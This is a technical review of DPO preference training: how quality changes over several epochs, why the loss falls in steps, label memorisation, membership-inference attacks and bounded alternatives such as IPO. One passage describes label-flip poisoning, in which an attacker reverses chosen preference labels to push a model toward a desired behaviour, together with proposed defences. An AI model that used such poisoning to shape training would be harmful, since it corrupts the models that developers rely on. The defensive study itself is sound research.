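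The peak sometimes comes after the first epoch. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs, then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was again not the best.

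## What happened in training runs of several epochs

In most published DPO runs with scores from several epochs, quality held steady or kept improving for at least two epochs, but in some it fell. These results only partly support the practice of many developers, who stop after one epoch because they expect the model to overfit when it trains on the same pairs again.

### Zephyr-7B

The best-known exception to the rule is Zephyr-7B, the chat model behind the training log discussed earlier. In *ZEPHYR*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained Mistral-7B for one epoch with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and then for three epochs with DPO. They used β = 0.1, a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 32 pairs. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. The highest-rated response was the chosen one, and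 the rejected one was picked at random from the other three.

Training accuracy was perfect after one epoch, which Tunstall and colleagues took as a sign of strong overfitting. To their surprise, the chat scores still improved:

| DPO epochs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| 1 | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 7.34 | 90.6% |

MT-Bench has GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 10, while AlpacaEval has it compare them with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The first epoch raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.4 points, less than its standard error. The next two epochs added 4.5 points, almost three times the standard error of that difference.

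Tunstall and colleagues also report that longer DPO made the model worse if supervised fine-tuning had lasted more than one epoch. Their evidence is a grid of MT-Bench scores, from 6.98 to 7.26, for one to three epochs of each stage. They name one epoch of fine-tuning and three of DPO as the best combination, so its score in the grid is presumably 7.26, but their main results give 7.34 for the same recipe. If one recipe's score can change by 0.08 between measurements, a grid that spans only 0.28 is weak evidence about which combination is best. Lambert raises the same doubt in Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, noting that researchers often regard MT-Bench differences of this size as noise.

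### Runs that improved or levelled off

The Allen Institute for AI copied Zephyr's settings for Tülu 2 70B, which is ten times as large. According to Lambert, who worked on it, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5 points in the first epoch and by another 4 in the second. The third epoch was only marginally better, and the team chose it "for mostly vibes reasons". They had time for just one run, which took several weeks.

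*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) tested whether a chat model can avoid a topic after being told not to mention it. DPO raised the success rate of OpenHermes-7B from 65.6% to 80.2% in one epoch, and the next two epochs together added 2.6 points.

Results for much smaller models are less clear. The *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes two models with 1.57 billion parameters, trained for five epochs on UltraFeedback. Their MT-Bench scores went up and down with no obvious trend. One model did best after the second epoch and the other after the fourth, and each model's best and worst epochs differed by 0.30 points. Weakening the penalty on repeated words during generation had a much larger effect, lowering the first model's score from 3.73 to 2.52.

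*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, to forecast events. Each model wrote two forecasts, with reasoning, for questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and the forecast closer to the actual outcome became the chosen response. Accuracy levelled off at the fifth epoch for Phi-4 and at the fourth for DeepSeek-R1. On 2,300 later questions, training lowered the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) from 0.221 to 0.200 for Phi-4 and from about 0.21 to 0.197 for DeepSeek-R1.

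Turtel and colleagues also trained a control version of each model the same way, but with random labels. Random labels follow no rule, so a model can fit them only by memorising them or picking up chance patterns. Even so, the Phi-4 control forecast slightly better than the original model, and the DeepSeek-R1 control did about as well as its original. Fitting noise therefore did not measurably reduce average accuracy in this task.

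Training on the correct labels made the forecasts more extreme. The share of questions with a very poor Brier score, above 0.5, rose from 7.5% to 8.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 7.3% to 8.9% for Phi-4. The share with a very good score, below 0.05, rose much more, from 23% to 33% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 21% to 36% for Phi-4.

### Runs that got worse

Barla and colleagues found the clearest decline on UltraFeedback, where the win rate against the initial model dropped sharply after the first few epochs. They measured it on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the benchmark, and saw the drop with every model they tried.

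The proposed remedy, PEPO, splits the data between several models and favours responses to which all of them assign high probability. With two models in the group, or three for Llama, the win rate rose and then held steady. Each model trains on the DPO loss with a constant added to the margin, so the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows. The theory behind PEPO assumes that something else caps the margin. The result suggests that much of the decline came from errors that differed between models and could be filtered out by the group. But each model also trains on only a half or a third of the pairs, so it takes fewer steps per epoch, and part of PEPO's effect may have been to delay the decline.

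A decline appeared sooner in *POET* (2025), which used DPO to train language models that rewrite people's prompts for image generators. Each training round used 10,000 of about 60,000 examples, so six rounds made one epoch. All the scores improved during the first epoch. After that, the images continued to match the prompts more closely, but their quality and visual appeal declined, and the average win rate fell. *POET* concluded that one pass through the data was enough.

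Two variants of DPO changed little after their first or second epoch. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) added a second term to the loss that trains the model to explain why the chosen response is better. The resulting models' win rate against a plain DPO model stayed between 71% and 76% for three epochs, with error bars of up to three points. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several modifications of DPO, found three epochs best and a fourth slightly worse. Neither result can show how long plain DPO should run, because these modifications also affect what the model learns from repeated pairs.

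| Source | Model | Preference data | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Score after each epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunstall and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | UltraFeedback | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | MT-Bench: 7.00 after one, 7.34 after three |
| Interconnects | Tülu 2 70B | UltraFeedback | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | AlpacaEval: up 5 points, up 4, up slightly |
| *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* | OpenHermes-7B | Topic avoidance | 0.5 | – | 3 | Success: 80.2%, 81.2%, 82.8% |
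| *1.5-Pints Technical Report* | 1.5-Pints-2K | UltraFeedback | – | – | 5 | MT-Bench: 3.67, 3.73, 3.62, 3.43, 3.61 |
| *1.5-Pints Technical Report* | 1.5-Pints-16K | UltraFeedback | – | – | 5 | MT-Bench: 3.12, 3.10, 3.16, 3.40, 3.30 |
| Turtel and colleagues | Phi-4 14B | 9,427 forecast pairs | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 5 | Accuracy level from the fifth |
| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 9,427 forecast pairs | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 4 | Accuracy level from the fourth |
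| Barla and colleagues | Four models, 7B to 34B | UltraFeedback | – | – | several | AlpacaEval 2: up for a few epochs, then sharply down |
| *POET* | Prompt rewriters | About 60,000 examples | – | – | more than 1 | Win rate: up in the first, then down |
| Just and colleagues | DPO variant, general explanations | 12,000 pairs | – | – | 3 | Win rate over DPO: 76%, 75%, 74% |
| Just and colleagues | DPO variant, detailed explanations | 12,000 pairs | – | – | 3 | Win rate over DPO: 74%, 71%, 74% |
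| *RainbowPO* | DPO variant | – | – | 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 4 | AlpacaEval: 46.4 after one, 50.9 after two, 50.6 after four |

### Why the training loss falls in steps

When DPO training runs for several epochs, the training loss often changes little within an epoch and drops suddenly when the next one begins. In the log that Hugging Face published with Zephyr, the loss fell from 0.50 to 0.09 at the start of the second epoch and from 0.13 to 0.02 at the start of the third.

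The steps appear because the software computes the loss on each batch just before the model trains on it. Within an epoch, the model has therefore already trained on each pair the same number of times when the software computes that pair's loss, and this number goes up by one at the start of each new epoch.

Suppose the model's general learning gives any new pair a margin of 0.5, and each time the model trains on a pair, that pair's margin alone rises by 2. The recorded loss is then 0.474 throughout the first epoch, 0.079 in the second and 0.011 in the third, close to the losses in Zephyr's log. The loss on held-out pairs stays at 0.474. A rule that carried over to new pairs would lower the held-out loss too, so a sudden drop in the training loss alone must come from something the model learned about individual pairs.

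In a run of only one epoch, the training and validation losses should stay close together. The log for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, which was trained for one epoch on about 61,000 pairs, lists both losses at four points, and they never differ by more than 0.01.

The staircase also gives some idea of how long the effect of training once on a pair lasts. Training software usually reshuffles the pairs for each epoch. At the start of the second epoch, the model last saw the next pair half an epoch earlier on average, and this gap grows to one and a half epochs by the end. If the model forgot pairs quickly, the loss would rise during the epoch. In Zephyr's log it fell, from an average of about 0.12 in the first half of the second epoch to 0.09 in the second half. An epoch had about 1,940 steps, so the effect seems to have lasted for thousands of steps.

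Meanwhile, the margins on held-out pairs kept growing:

| End of epoch | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out margin | Log-ratio gap | Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.497 | 0.529 | 1.42 | 14.2 | -5.3 | -19.6 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.602 | 2.38 | 23.8 | -18.7 | -42.4 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.752 | 3.79 | 37.9 | -45.2 | -83.1 |

In this run, the model's chat scores rose even though the log-probability of the held-out chosen responses fell by about 40 units after the first epoch.

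The margin grew more in the third epoch than in the second, even though the learning rate was lower and the average gradient weight on the training pairs was at most about 0.02. Plain gradient descent would have slowed down much more, but Hugging Face used Adam, which compensates for much of the shrinkage in the gradients.

The held-out accuracies in this log are all multiples of 1/64, so the software probably computed them on only 64 pairs. Their standard error would then be about five points, and the fall from 80% at the lowest held-out loss to 78% at the end of the run would be a difference of one pair. The margins may come from the same small sample.

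### What separates the runs that declined

Datasets differ so much in size that epochs are a poor unit for comparing runs. Counting repeats, five epochs on the 9,427 pairs of Turtel and colleagues come to about 47,000 pairs, and three epochs on the 12,000 pairs of Just and colleagues come to 36,000. Both totals are smaller than one epoch on the 62,000 pairs in Zephyr's run. *D2PO* (2024) trained its initial models for up to five epochs on 1,600 pairs and usually kept a checkpoint from the first three epochs, after at most 4,800 pairs. These smaller runs are evidence that a model can train on the same pairs repeatedly without getting worse, but they provide little evidence about three epochs on a large dataset.

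An epoch also moves some models much further than others, mainly because of β and the learning rate. The one-epoch run in the zephyr-7b-dpo-full log ended with a held-out margin of 0.81, compared with Zephyr's 3.79 after three epochs. Between steps 100 and 200 of the one-epoch run, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 24.8 while their implicit reward fell by 0.248, so β was 0.01. Dividing the margin by β gives a final log-ratio gap of 81, which is more than twice Zephyr's 38 even though the run had a smaller margin and fewer epochs.

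With a large β, a pair's gradient weight fades after only a small log-ratio gap. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* suggests that its high β may explain why the second and third epochs added so little.

The table does not show the effect of the learning rate on its own. Turtel and colleagues used a rate a hundred times Zephyr's, but they trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), for which higher rates are normal. Lambert credits the low rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ with much of DPO's early success. Many practitioners found it confusingly low, since the usual default of 3 × 10⁻⁴ is 600 times higher.

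Differences in prior fine-tuning or dataset cannot explain why Barla and colleagues saw a decline and Tunstall and colleagues did not. Both teams trained on UltraFeedback, and one of the models that declined started from mistral-7b-sft-beta, the same fine-tuned model that Tunstall and colleagues used to train Zephyr. The two results may be consistent, because Tunstall and colleagues stopped after three epochs, and Barla and colleagues also saw improvement over the first few. Zephyr might have declined too if training had continued.

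There is only weak evidence that extra supervised fine-tuning makes a later decline more likely. It comes from Zephyr's noisy grid, and the 1.5-Pints models, which had two epochs of fine-tuning before DPO, showed no consistent decline over five epochs of DPO.

Larger datasets may delay overfitting. *SEE-DPO* (2024), a study of image generators, found early overfitting in some setups but not in the one that used a dataset of more than 800,000 images. It suggests that the size of the dataset helped, though the setups also differed in other ways. Adding pairs does not always help. When Just and colleagues trained plain DPO models on increasing amounts of UltraFeedback, up to 12,000 pairs, the win rate over the fine-tuned model fell as the dataset grew. They suspect that DPO exploited length, because UltraFeedback's chosen responses average 1,305 characters and its rejected ones 1,124.

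Whether a run seems to decline can depend on the measure used. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also judges MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so a model that learns GPT-4's particular preferences will score well on both. Lambert describes this as a possible form of contamination that is hard to measure. DPO also greatly lowered Zephyr's and Tülu 2's scores on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, while their chat scores rose. A developer who measured only how well the images matched the prompts in *POET* would have kept training.

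Accuracy on preference pairs is a poor substitute for judging responses here as well. Yan and colleagues inferred that their DPO model had overfitted from its accuracy, which improved much more slowly after the second epoch. That slowdown alone does not show overfitting, because accuracy was still improving and every model that learns from a fixed dataset eventually slows down.

### How developers decide when to stop

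The simplest policy is to train for one epoch. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* preferred this, even though scores were still rising slowly, to keep the model useful for ordinary chat. The Olmo 3 team also used one epoch and adjusted the number of pairs within it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) instead used two epochs for all its DPO experiments, with β = 0.1, a batch size of 32 and the same peak learning rate as Zephyr.

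Most of these recipes lower the learning rate to zero by a fixed final step, which limits how far the margin can grow. In the third epoch of Zephyr's run, the held-out margin rose from 2.59 to 3.64 in 400 steps, then gained only 0.15 over the last 1,500 as the learning rate fell from about 29% of its peak to zero. Training stopped because the schedule ended, while the loss still had a downward slope.

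The learning-rate schedule also makes it harder to tell whether a second or third epoch is worthwhile. In a three-epoch run like Zephyr's, the learning rate is still at about 74% of its peak when the first epoch ends, whereas in a one-epoch run it has reached zero. A checkpoint saved after the first epoch of a long run therefore differs from the final model of a one-epoch run. Tülu 2's later gains came from a single long run, so some of them may be due to the falling learning rate rather than the repeated data. To compare one epoch with three fairly, a developer has to train two models, each with its own schedule.

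Many teams save several checkpoints and keep the one whose responses score best with a judge. This is safer than choosing by held-out loss. In Zephyr's log, that loss was lowest early in the first epoch, but the chat scores were higher after three epochs than after one.

When scores are noisy, the highest one tends to be too high. Among nine equally good models, each scored with a standard error of 0.1, the top score will be about 0.15 too high on average. The developers of 1.5-Pints chose between epochs whose MT-Bench scores differed by a few tenths of a point or less, and Lambert says research laboratories commonly choose the highest score. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts would remove this bias from its reported score, but would not show whether another checkpoint was better.

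## Evidence that the model memorises its training pairs

A model might memorise a preference pair by fitting its label without learning any rule that would predict it. It might also learn to reproduce the text of a response, or training might leave a statistical trace that lets an outsider work out that the pair was in the training set. In DPO models, the evidence is strongest for statistical traces and fairly good for memorised labels. It is weak for reproduced text, because the main study used a different loss.

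| What the model retains | How to test for it | Result if it retains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Reverse some training labels and measure how often the model agrees with them | Close to 0% if it has learned the correct rule |
| Text | Give the model the start of a training example and compare its continuation with the original | No more matches than from a model that never trained on it |
| A trace | Score training pairs and new pairs, and see how well the scores separate them | No better than guessing |

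### Fitting labels that follow no rule

Suppose 20% of the training labels are reversed. A model that has learned only the correct rule will match 80% of the labels, while one that has memorised every label will match all of them. The two could still perform equally well on new pairs. Most experiments with reversed labels measure performance only on new pairs or prompts, so they show how much the reversed labels harm performance but not whether the model has memorised them.

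*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) tested this kind of noise on film reviews. GPT-2 Large wrote four continuations of each review's opening, and a sentiment classifier labelled the more positive one in each pair as better. The researchers then reversed each of 10,000 training labels with a probability of 40%. They trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 epochs, and had the classifier score the reviews that the trained model wrote:

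| Method | Labels | 200 steps | 400 steps | 600 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Correct | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 40% reversed | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| IPO | 40% reversed | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 40% reversed | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | 40% reversed | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The final DPO scores had a standard deviation of 0.32, as they would if 88% of the reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0. So the noise probably made a minority of the reviews negative instead of making all of them slightly less positive. Repeated exposure to the reversed labels did not cause the drop in score, because the lowest score came at step 400, before the model had trained on any pair twice, and the score did not fall again in the second epoch.

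A separate reward model gave no protection in this experiment. When the researchers trained one on the same noisy labels and then ran PPO, the reviews scored 0.78, compared with 0.88 for DPO. The PPO stage could also have affected the result, so this is only an indirect comparison of DPO's implicit reward with an ordinary reward model.

Robust DPO corrects the loss using the share ε of reversed labels, which the developer has to know or guess:

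[(1 - ε) × loss on the given label - ε × loss on the opposite label] / (1 - 2ε)

Averaged over random reversals, this loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. It helps because label noise in ordinary DPO limits the margin for a general rule, but not for a model that can store each label. For example, a model that could learn only a general preference for positive reviews might have margin m on every correctly labelled pair and -m on every reversed one. Under ordinary DPO, the reversed pairs gain weight in the gradient as m grows. With 40% of pairs reversed, the gradients from the two groups cancel at m = log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Beyond that point, the loss can fall only if the model distinguishes individual pairs.

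Under robust DPO at ε = 0.4, each pair's gradient weight is σ(-m) + 2, where m is now that pair's own margin. The correct pairs outweigh the reversed ones at every finite margin, and the loss on any single pair goes to minus infinity as its margin grows. Robust DPO therefore pushes margins up harder than DPO does, yet its reviews kept a score of 0.99. IPO and SLiC have a stopping point but did not prevent the damage, so on this task the direction of training mattered more than whether the margin had a limit.

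Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, varied the share of reversed labels from 0% to 50%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on persona statements like those in their earlier experiments, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, and averaged the results over ten runs. Held-out accuracy stayed high at larger noise rates for statements about a willingness to make "acausal trades" than for statements about removing safety precautions. When half the labels are reversed, they carry no information, so accuracy should fall to chance.

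Im and Li attribute the difference to the distance between the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement. The distance between their averages was 18.3 for the acausal trades and 5.1 for the safety precautions. When the groups are far apart, a simple rule separates them, and the correctly labelled majority determines that rule. Their guarantee covers only a limited number of training steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, so it does not apply to a model trained long enough to fit every label.

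*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) found that DPO coped well with noise in individual responses but was vulnerable to reversed labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse. In a model whose log-ratio gap has a constant gradient φ, reversing a pair changes its contribution to the loss gradient from -βσ(-m)φ to βσ(m)φ, a difference of exactly βφ whatever the margin m. An attacker can pick pairs whose φ point towards the behaviour they want, and each reversal shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training. Yang and colleagues propose removing or down-weighting the pairs with the greatest potential impact.

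The best evidence that DPO memorises labels in a full-scale run comes from Zephyr, which reached perfect accuracy on its training pairs after one epoch but only about 80% on held-out pairs. A rule that gets one in five new pairs wrong cannot explain a perfect training score, so the model must have fitted many of the training labels individually. The gap is about four times the standard error of the held-out figure.

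### Reproducing training text

A model can learn that one answer should gain probability relative to another without being able to write out either, so it can store the preference label without storing the text.

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, tested recall with 6,554 Python examples that Gemini Ultra had written. They gave each model the code around a missing passage and compared its most likely completion with the original. A completion counted as a match if the number of edits needed to make the two identical was at most 10% of the length of the longer text. A match counted as memorised only if a control model that had not trained on these examples failed to produce one. The control is important because code is often predictable, and any competent model can close a bracket or repeat a variable name without having trained on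 the file.

In one part of the dataset, the missing passage was a random line of code. In the other, it was a file path, and the researchers had put invented paths that looked like personal information into about half the examples.

| Training | Model | Lines of code recalled | File paths recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning on the examples | Gemini Nano-1 (1.8B) | 17.6% | 50% |
| RLHF, with the examples in the reward model's data | Gemini Nano-1 (1.8B) | 0.9% | 0% |
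| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Pappu and colleagues conclude that learning directly from preferences carries a higher risk of recall than RLHF. Their result for lines of code supports this, although the IPO and RLHF runs started from different base models. Their result for file paths supports it much less, because recall was almost as rare under IPO as under RLHF.

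The study also did not test DPO, and its results may not carry over. IPO has a finite target margin, so these models learned to reproduce text without any incentive to increase the margin indefinitely. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses and often that of chosen ones too, which should make both harder to reproduce. A DPO model might still reproduce text it learned earlier. In a separate test, Pappu and colleagues found 319 examples that a model had memorised during ordinary fine-tuning, and 43% to 47% of them remained memorised after reinforcement learning. Developers often fine-tune on the chosen responses before DPO, so a model's ability to reproduce one does not by itself show that DPO caused the memorisation.

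### Telling training pairs from new ones

In a membership-inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to determine whether it was trained on a particular example. Researchers measure success with AUROC, the probability that the attack scores a random training example higher than a random new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed an attack for preference pairs. It computes

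π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) - π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)

and treats a high value as a sign that the pair was in the training set. These are the same probability ratios that DPO uses in its implicit rewards, without the logarithms. The attacker needs the reference model or something similar, which is realistic for models built on open weights.

One study compared DPO with PPO on two datasets. The first contained questions and answers from Stack Exchange, with users' votes as preferences, and the second contained film reviews, with positive ones preferred.

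| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | Film reviews, DPO | Film reviews, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| Open-LLaMA 7B | 0.907 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

On Stack Exchange, the attack almost always separated training pairs from new ones after DPO, but did little better than guessing after PPO. Attacks that used the text's predictability without comparing it to the reference model reached only 0.54 to 0.60 on the chosen answers for one Mistral-7B model trained with DPO. The ratio attack reached 0.80 on those answers alone. Training data is therefore identifiable mostly from how DPO changed the text's probability, rather than from the final probability itself.

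Preferring the positive film review is an easy rule to learn, and Mistral-7B passed 90% accuracy within a fifth of an epoch. New pairs then get large margins too, so a large margin no longer identifies a training pair. Users' votes on technical answers are much harder to predict, so the model has more to store about each pair. The DPO loss has no finite minimum on either dataset, so an unbounded margin is not enough to make training pairs detectable, and their labels must also contain something that the model's general rule does not predict.

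The settings may exaggerate the contrast with PPO. Feng and colleagues ran DPO for three epochs with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, about nine times the rate for PPO. A single epoch at a lower rate would probably lead to less memorisation. The researchers also attacked only the final language model. In RLHF, the reward model trains directly on the preference labels, and an attack on it might well succeed, but developers do not have to release it.

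The theoretical argument is less convincing than the experiments. It sets β to zero and assumes that both methods have reached a global optimum, so it is weak evidence about a DPO run that stops at a finite margin.

### Why fitted pairs can still be in the wrong order

A model can fit a preference label and still give the rejected response the higher probability. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured **ranking accuracy**, the share of pairs in which the chosen response is at least as probable as the rejected one. This differs from the accuracy in DPO training logs, which compares how much each response's probability has changed from its value under the reference model.

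Most open preference-trained models had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, it was 42% for a Zephyr DPO model and for Tülu 2 7B, and 40% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Part of the reason is that annotators tend to prefer longer responses, while every extra token lowers a response's total probability. Ranking by average log-probability per token instead raised the three figures to 53% or 54%, still close to chance.

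The DPO loss permits this because it gives credit for reducing the rejected response's lead, even if that lead does not disappear. Let c be the lead under the reference model, in units of log-probability. The margin is then

m = β × [log π(y_w|x) - log π(y_l|x) + c]

The two responses are equally likely when the difference between their log-probabilities is zero, so the model ranks them correctly only once m reaches βc. Chen and colleagues express this as a threshold for the loss, log(1 + e^(-βc)):

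| Rejected response's lead under the reference (c) | Loss needed at β = 0.1 | Loss needed at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.644 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.474 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.313 |

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of -150 and the rejected one -100, and training changes these to -145 and -125. At β = 0.1, the margin is 3 and the loss is only 0.049, but the rejected response is still e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely as the chosen one. A difference in length can easily produce the initial gap of 50. If both responses average a log-probability of -1 per token, the chosen response only has to be 50 tokens longer.

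Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues to see how often DPO corrects pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. When the held-out loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of these training pairs were in the right order. Many more changed order only long after the held-out loss had begun to rise. A model could have a positive margin on every training pair and still rank many of them wrongly, so low ranking accuracy is poor evidence against label memorisation.

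A higher ranking accuracy also does not guarantee better responses. During one epoch with Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate first rose together, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The held-out loss was still improving at that point, so the decline cannot be overfitting as measured by that loss.

### What learning theory guarantees for new pairs

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the implicit reward does carry over to new pairs. It studies "contextual preference accuracy", the probability that the trained model raises the odds of the preferred response on a new pair, relative to the reference model, with half credit for ties. This is the accuracy from DPO training logs, averaged over the whole population of pairs and judgements instead of a sample.

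They first show that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2E), where E is the model's expected loss on new pairs minus the lowest expected loss any predictor could achieve. An excess loss of 0.005, for example, allows a shortfall of at most 10 percentage points. Their Theorem 12 then bounds E, with high probability, by the sum of four terms:

- an approximation error, which shrinks as the network gets larger;
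- an error that arises if the preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model;
- eight times the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the network's possible scores can match random labels;
- a sampling error, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

More data and a larger network cannot remove the Bradley-Terry error. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 94% prefer A to C. If the true figure is also 80%, no set of rewards can match all three preferences.

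The theorem assumes that the preference pairs are independent, that both responses to a prompt come from the same distribution, and that the best scores vary smoothly. It also assumes that training finds the scores with the lowest loss on the data, or comes close. Wills and colleagues clip every implicit reward to between -B and B, so the guarantee covers a version of DPO in which no margin can exceed 2B. The guarantee also excludes preferences that are certain, such as a correct mathematical solution over an incorrect one.

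Even under these conditions, the guarantee is weak for datasets of realistic size. With B = 2, 170,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the sampling error alone is about 0.026, which allows an accuracy 23 points below the best possible.

If the network is flexible enough to memorise any set of labels, its Rademacher complexity is close to B, and the bound's complexity term alone is about 16. The loss before training is only 0.693, so the bound guarantees nothing. Such a model may still do well on new pairs, but a guarantee would need to take account of which solution training finds.

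## Tests of losses that do have a stopping point

If the unbounded margin caused all the damage described so far, a loss with a finite target would prevent it. Researchers have proposed many fixes for DPO, and their results can be used to test this explanation. Some fixes only give the margin a finite target. Others let it grow but restrain the probabilities of individual responses or change the data.

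### Where the margin comes to rest

The best-known loss with a finite target is IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which Azar and colleagues proposed alongside their criticism of DPO. They treat RLHF and DPO as maximising the average of log(p / (1 - p)), minus β times the KL divergence, where p is the probability that a judge prefers the model's response to one from the dataset. The log term goes to infinity as p approaches 1. IPO replaces it with p, which cannot exceed 1.

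Suppose a dataset contains two responses equally often and everyone prefers the first. The first beats a randomly drawn response 75% of the time (always against the second, half the time against itself), and the second does so 25% of the time. The rewards differ by 0.5, so the best log-ratio gap is 0.5/β. With one label per pair, the IPO loss is

(h - 1/(2β))²

This is zero at h = 1/(2β), where the margin is 0.5, and rises on both sides. If the reference model is uniform, the first response ends with a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. DPO would take it to 1 at every β. (The IPO runs in the tree and summarisation experiments had a target margin of 1, which is equivalent to halving β here.)

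A finite target can still be large. At β = 0.01 the target gap is 50, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 5 × 10²¹. In the one-epoch DPO run of Qu and colleagues at that β, the typical gap was about 46, still below the point where IPO would have stopped increasing it.

Label smoothing treats every label as if a share ε of judges had disagreed with it:

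(1 - ε) log(1 + e^(-m)) + ε log(1 + e^m)

This is the same formula as for labels that split 8 to 2, and it is lowest at m = log((1 - ε)/ε), or 2.2 when ε is 0.1. Robust DPO subtracts the loss on the opposite label instead of adding it, so it has no minimum at a finite m.

The hinge loss used in SLiC, max(0, 1 - m), falls at a constant rate until the margin reaches 1 and is flat beyond that. A pair past the threshold stops contributing to the gradient, although training on other pairs can still move its margin.

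IPO, label smoothing and the hinge loss set the same target for every pair, however strong the preference. Reward distillation, the alternative to DPO from Fisch and colleagues, sets a separate target for each. A developer first trains a reward model r, scores all the responses with it once, and then trains the language model to minimise

(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) - m)²

The margin rests at the difference between the two scores.

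| Loss | Resting margin | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | none |
| IPO | 0.5 | 5 |
| Hinge loss | 1 or more | 10 or more |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Reward distillation, scores 3 apart | 3 | 30 |

Because IPO sets the same target for every pair, its stopping point can be in the wrong place when pairs overlap. Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three labels: A over B, B over C and A over C. DPO moved all the probability to A, whereas the IPO loss at β = 1 is lowest when A has 45%, B 32% and C 23%. Without the A-over-C label, A would have 51% at the minimum. The extra label supports A but lowers its probability, because it pulls A's lead over C towards exactly one target when the other two labels imply a lead of two. Fisch and colleagues prove that this happens for ranked chains of any length above two.

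### IPO on language models

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. Jiang, Huang and Wei compared IPO with DPO on Mistral-7B in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2024). They fine-tuned the model on either HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, or worked mathematics problems, then ran one epoch of preference training on Anthropic's dialogues. The dialogues have little to do with mathematics, so any drop in the mathematics scores was a side effect of the preference training.

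| Test | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% | 86.1% |

IPO lost about as much mathematical ability as DPO. It did better on HellaSwag, where it lost 2.4 points and DPO lost 4.0, but it learned less from the dialogues. On TruthfulQA, which Jiang and colleagues consider relevant to the dialogues, IPO gained 1.5 points after the mathematics fine-tuning and DPO gained 3.9.

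The last column is their own method, Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO). Its preference term maximises

π(y_w|x) / (π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x))

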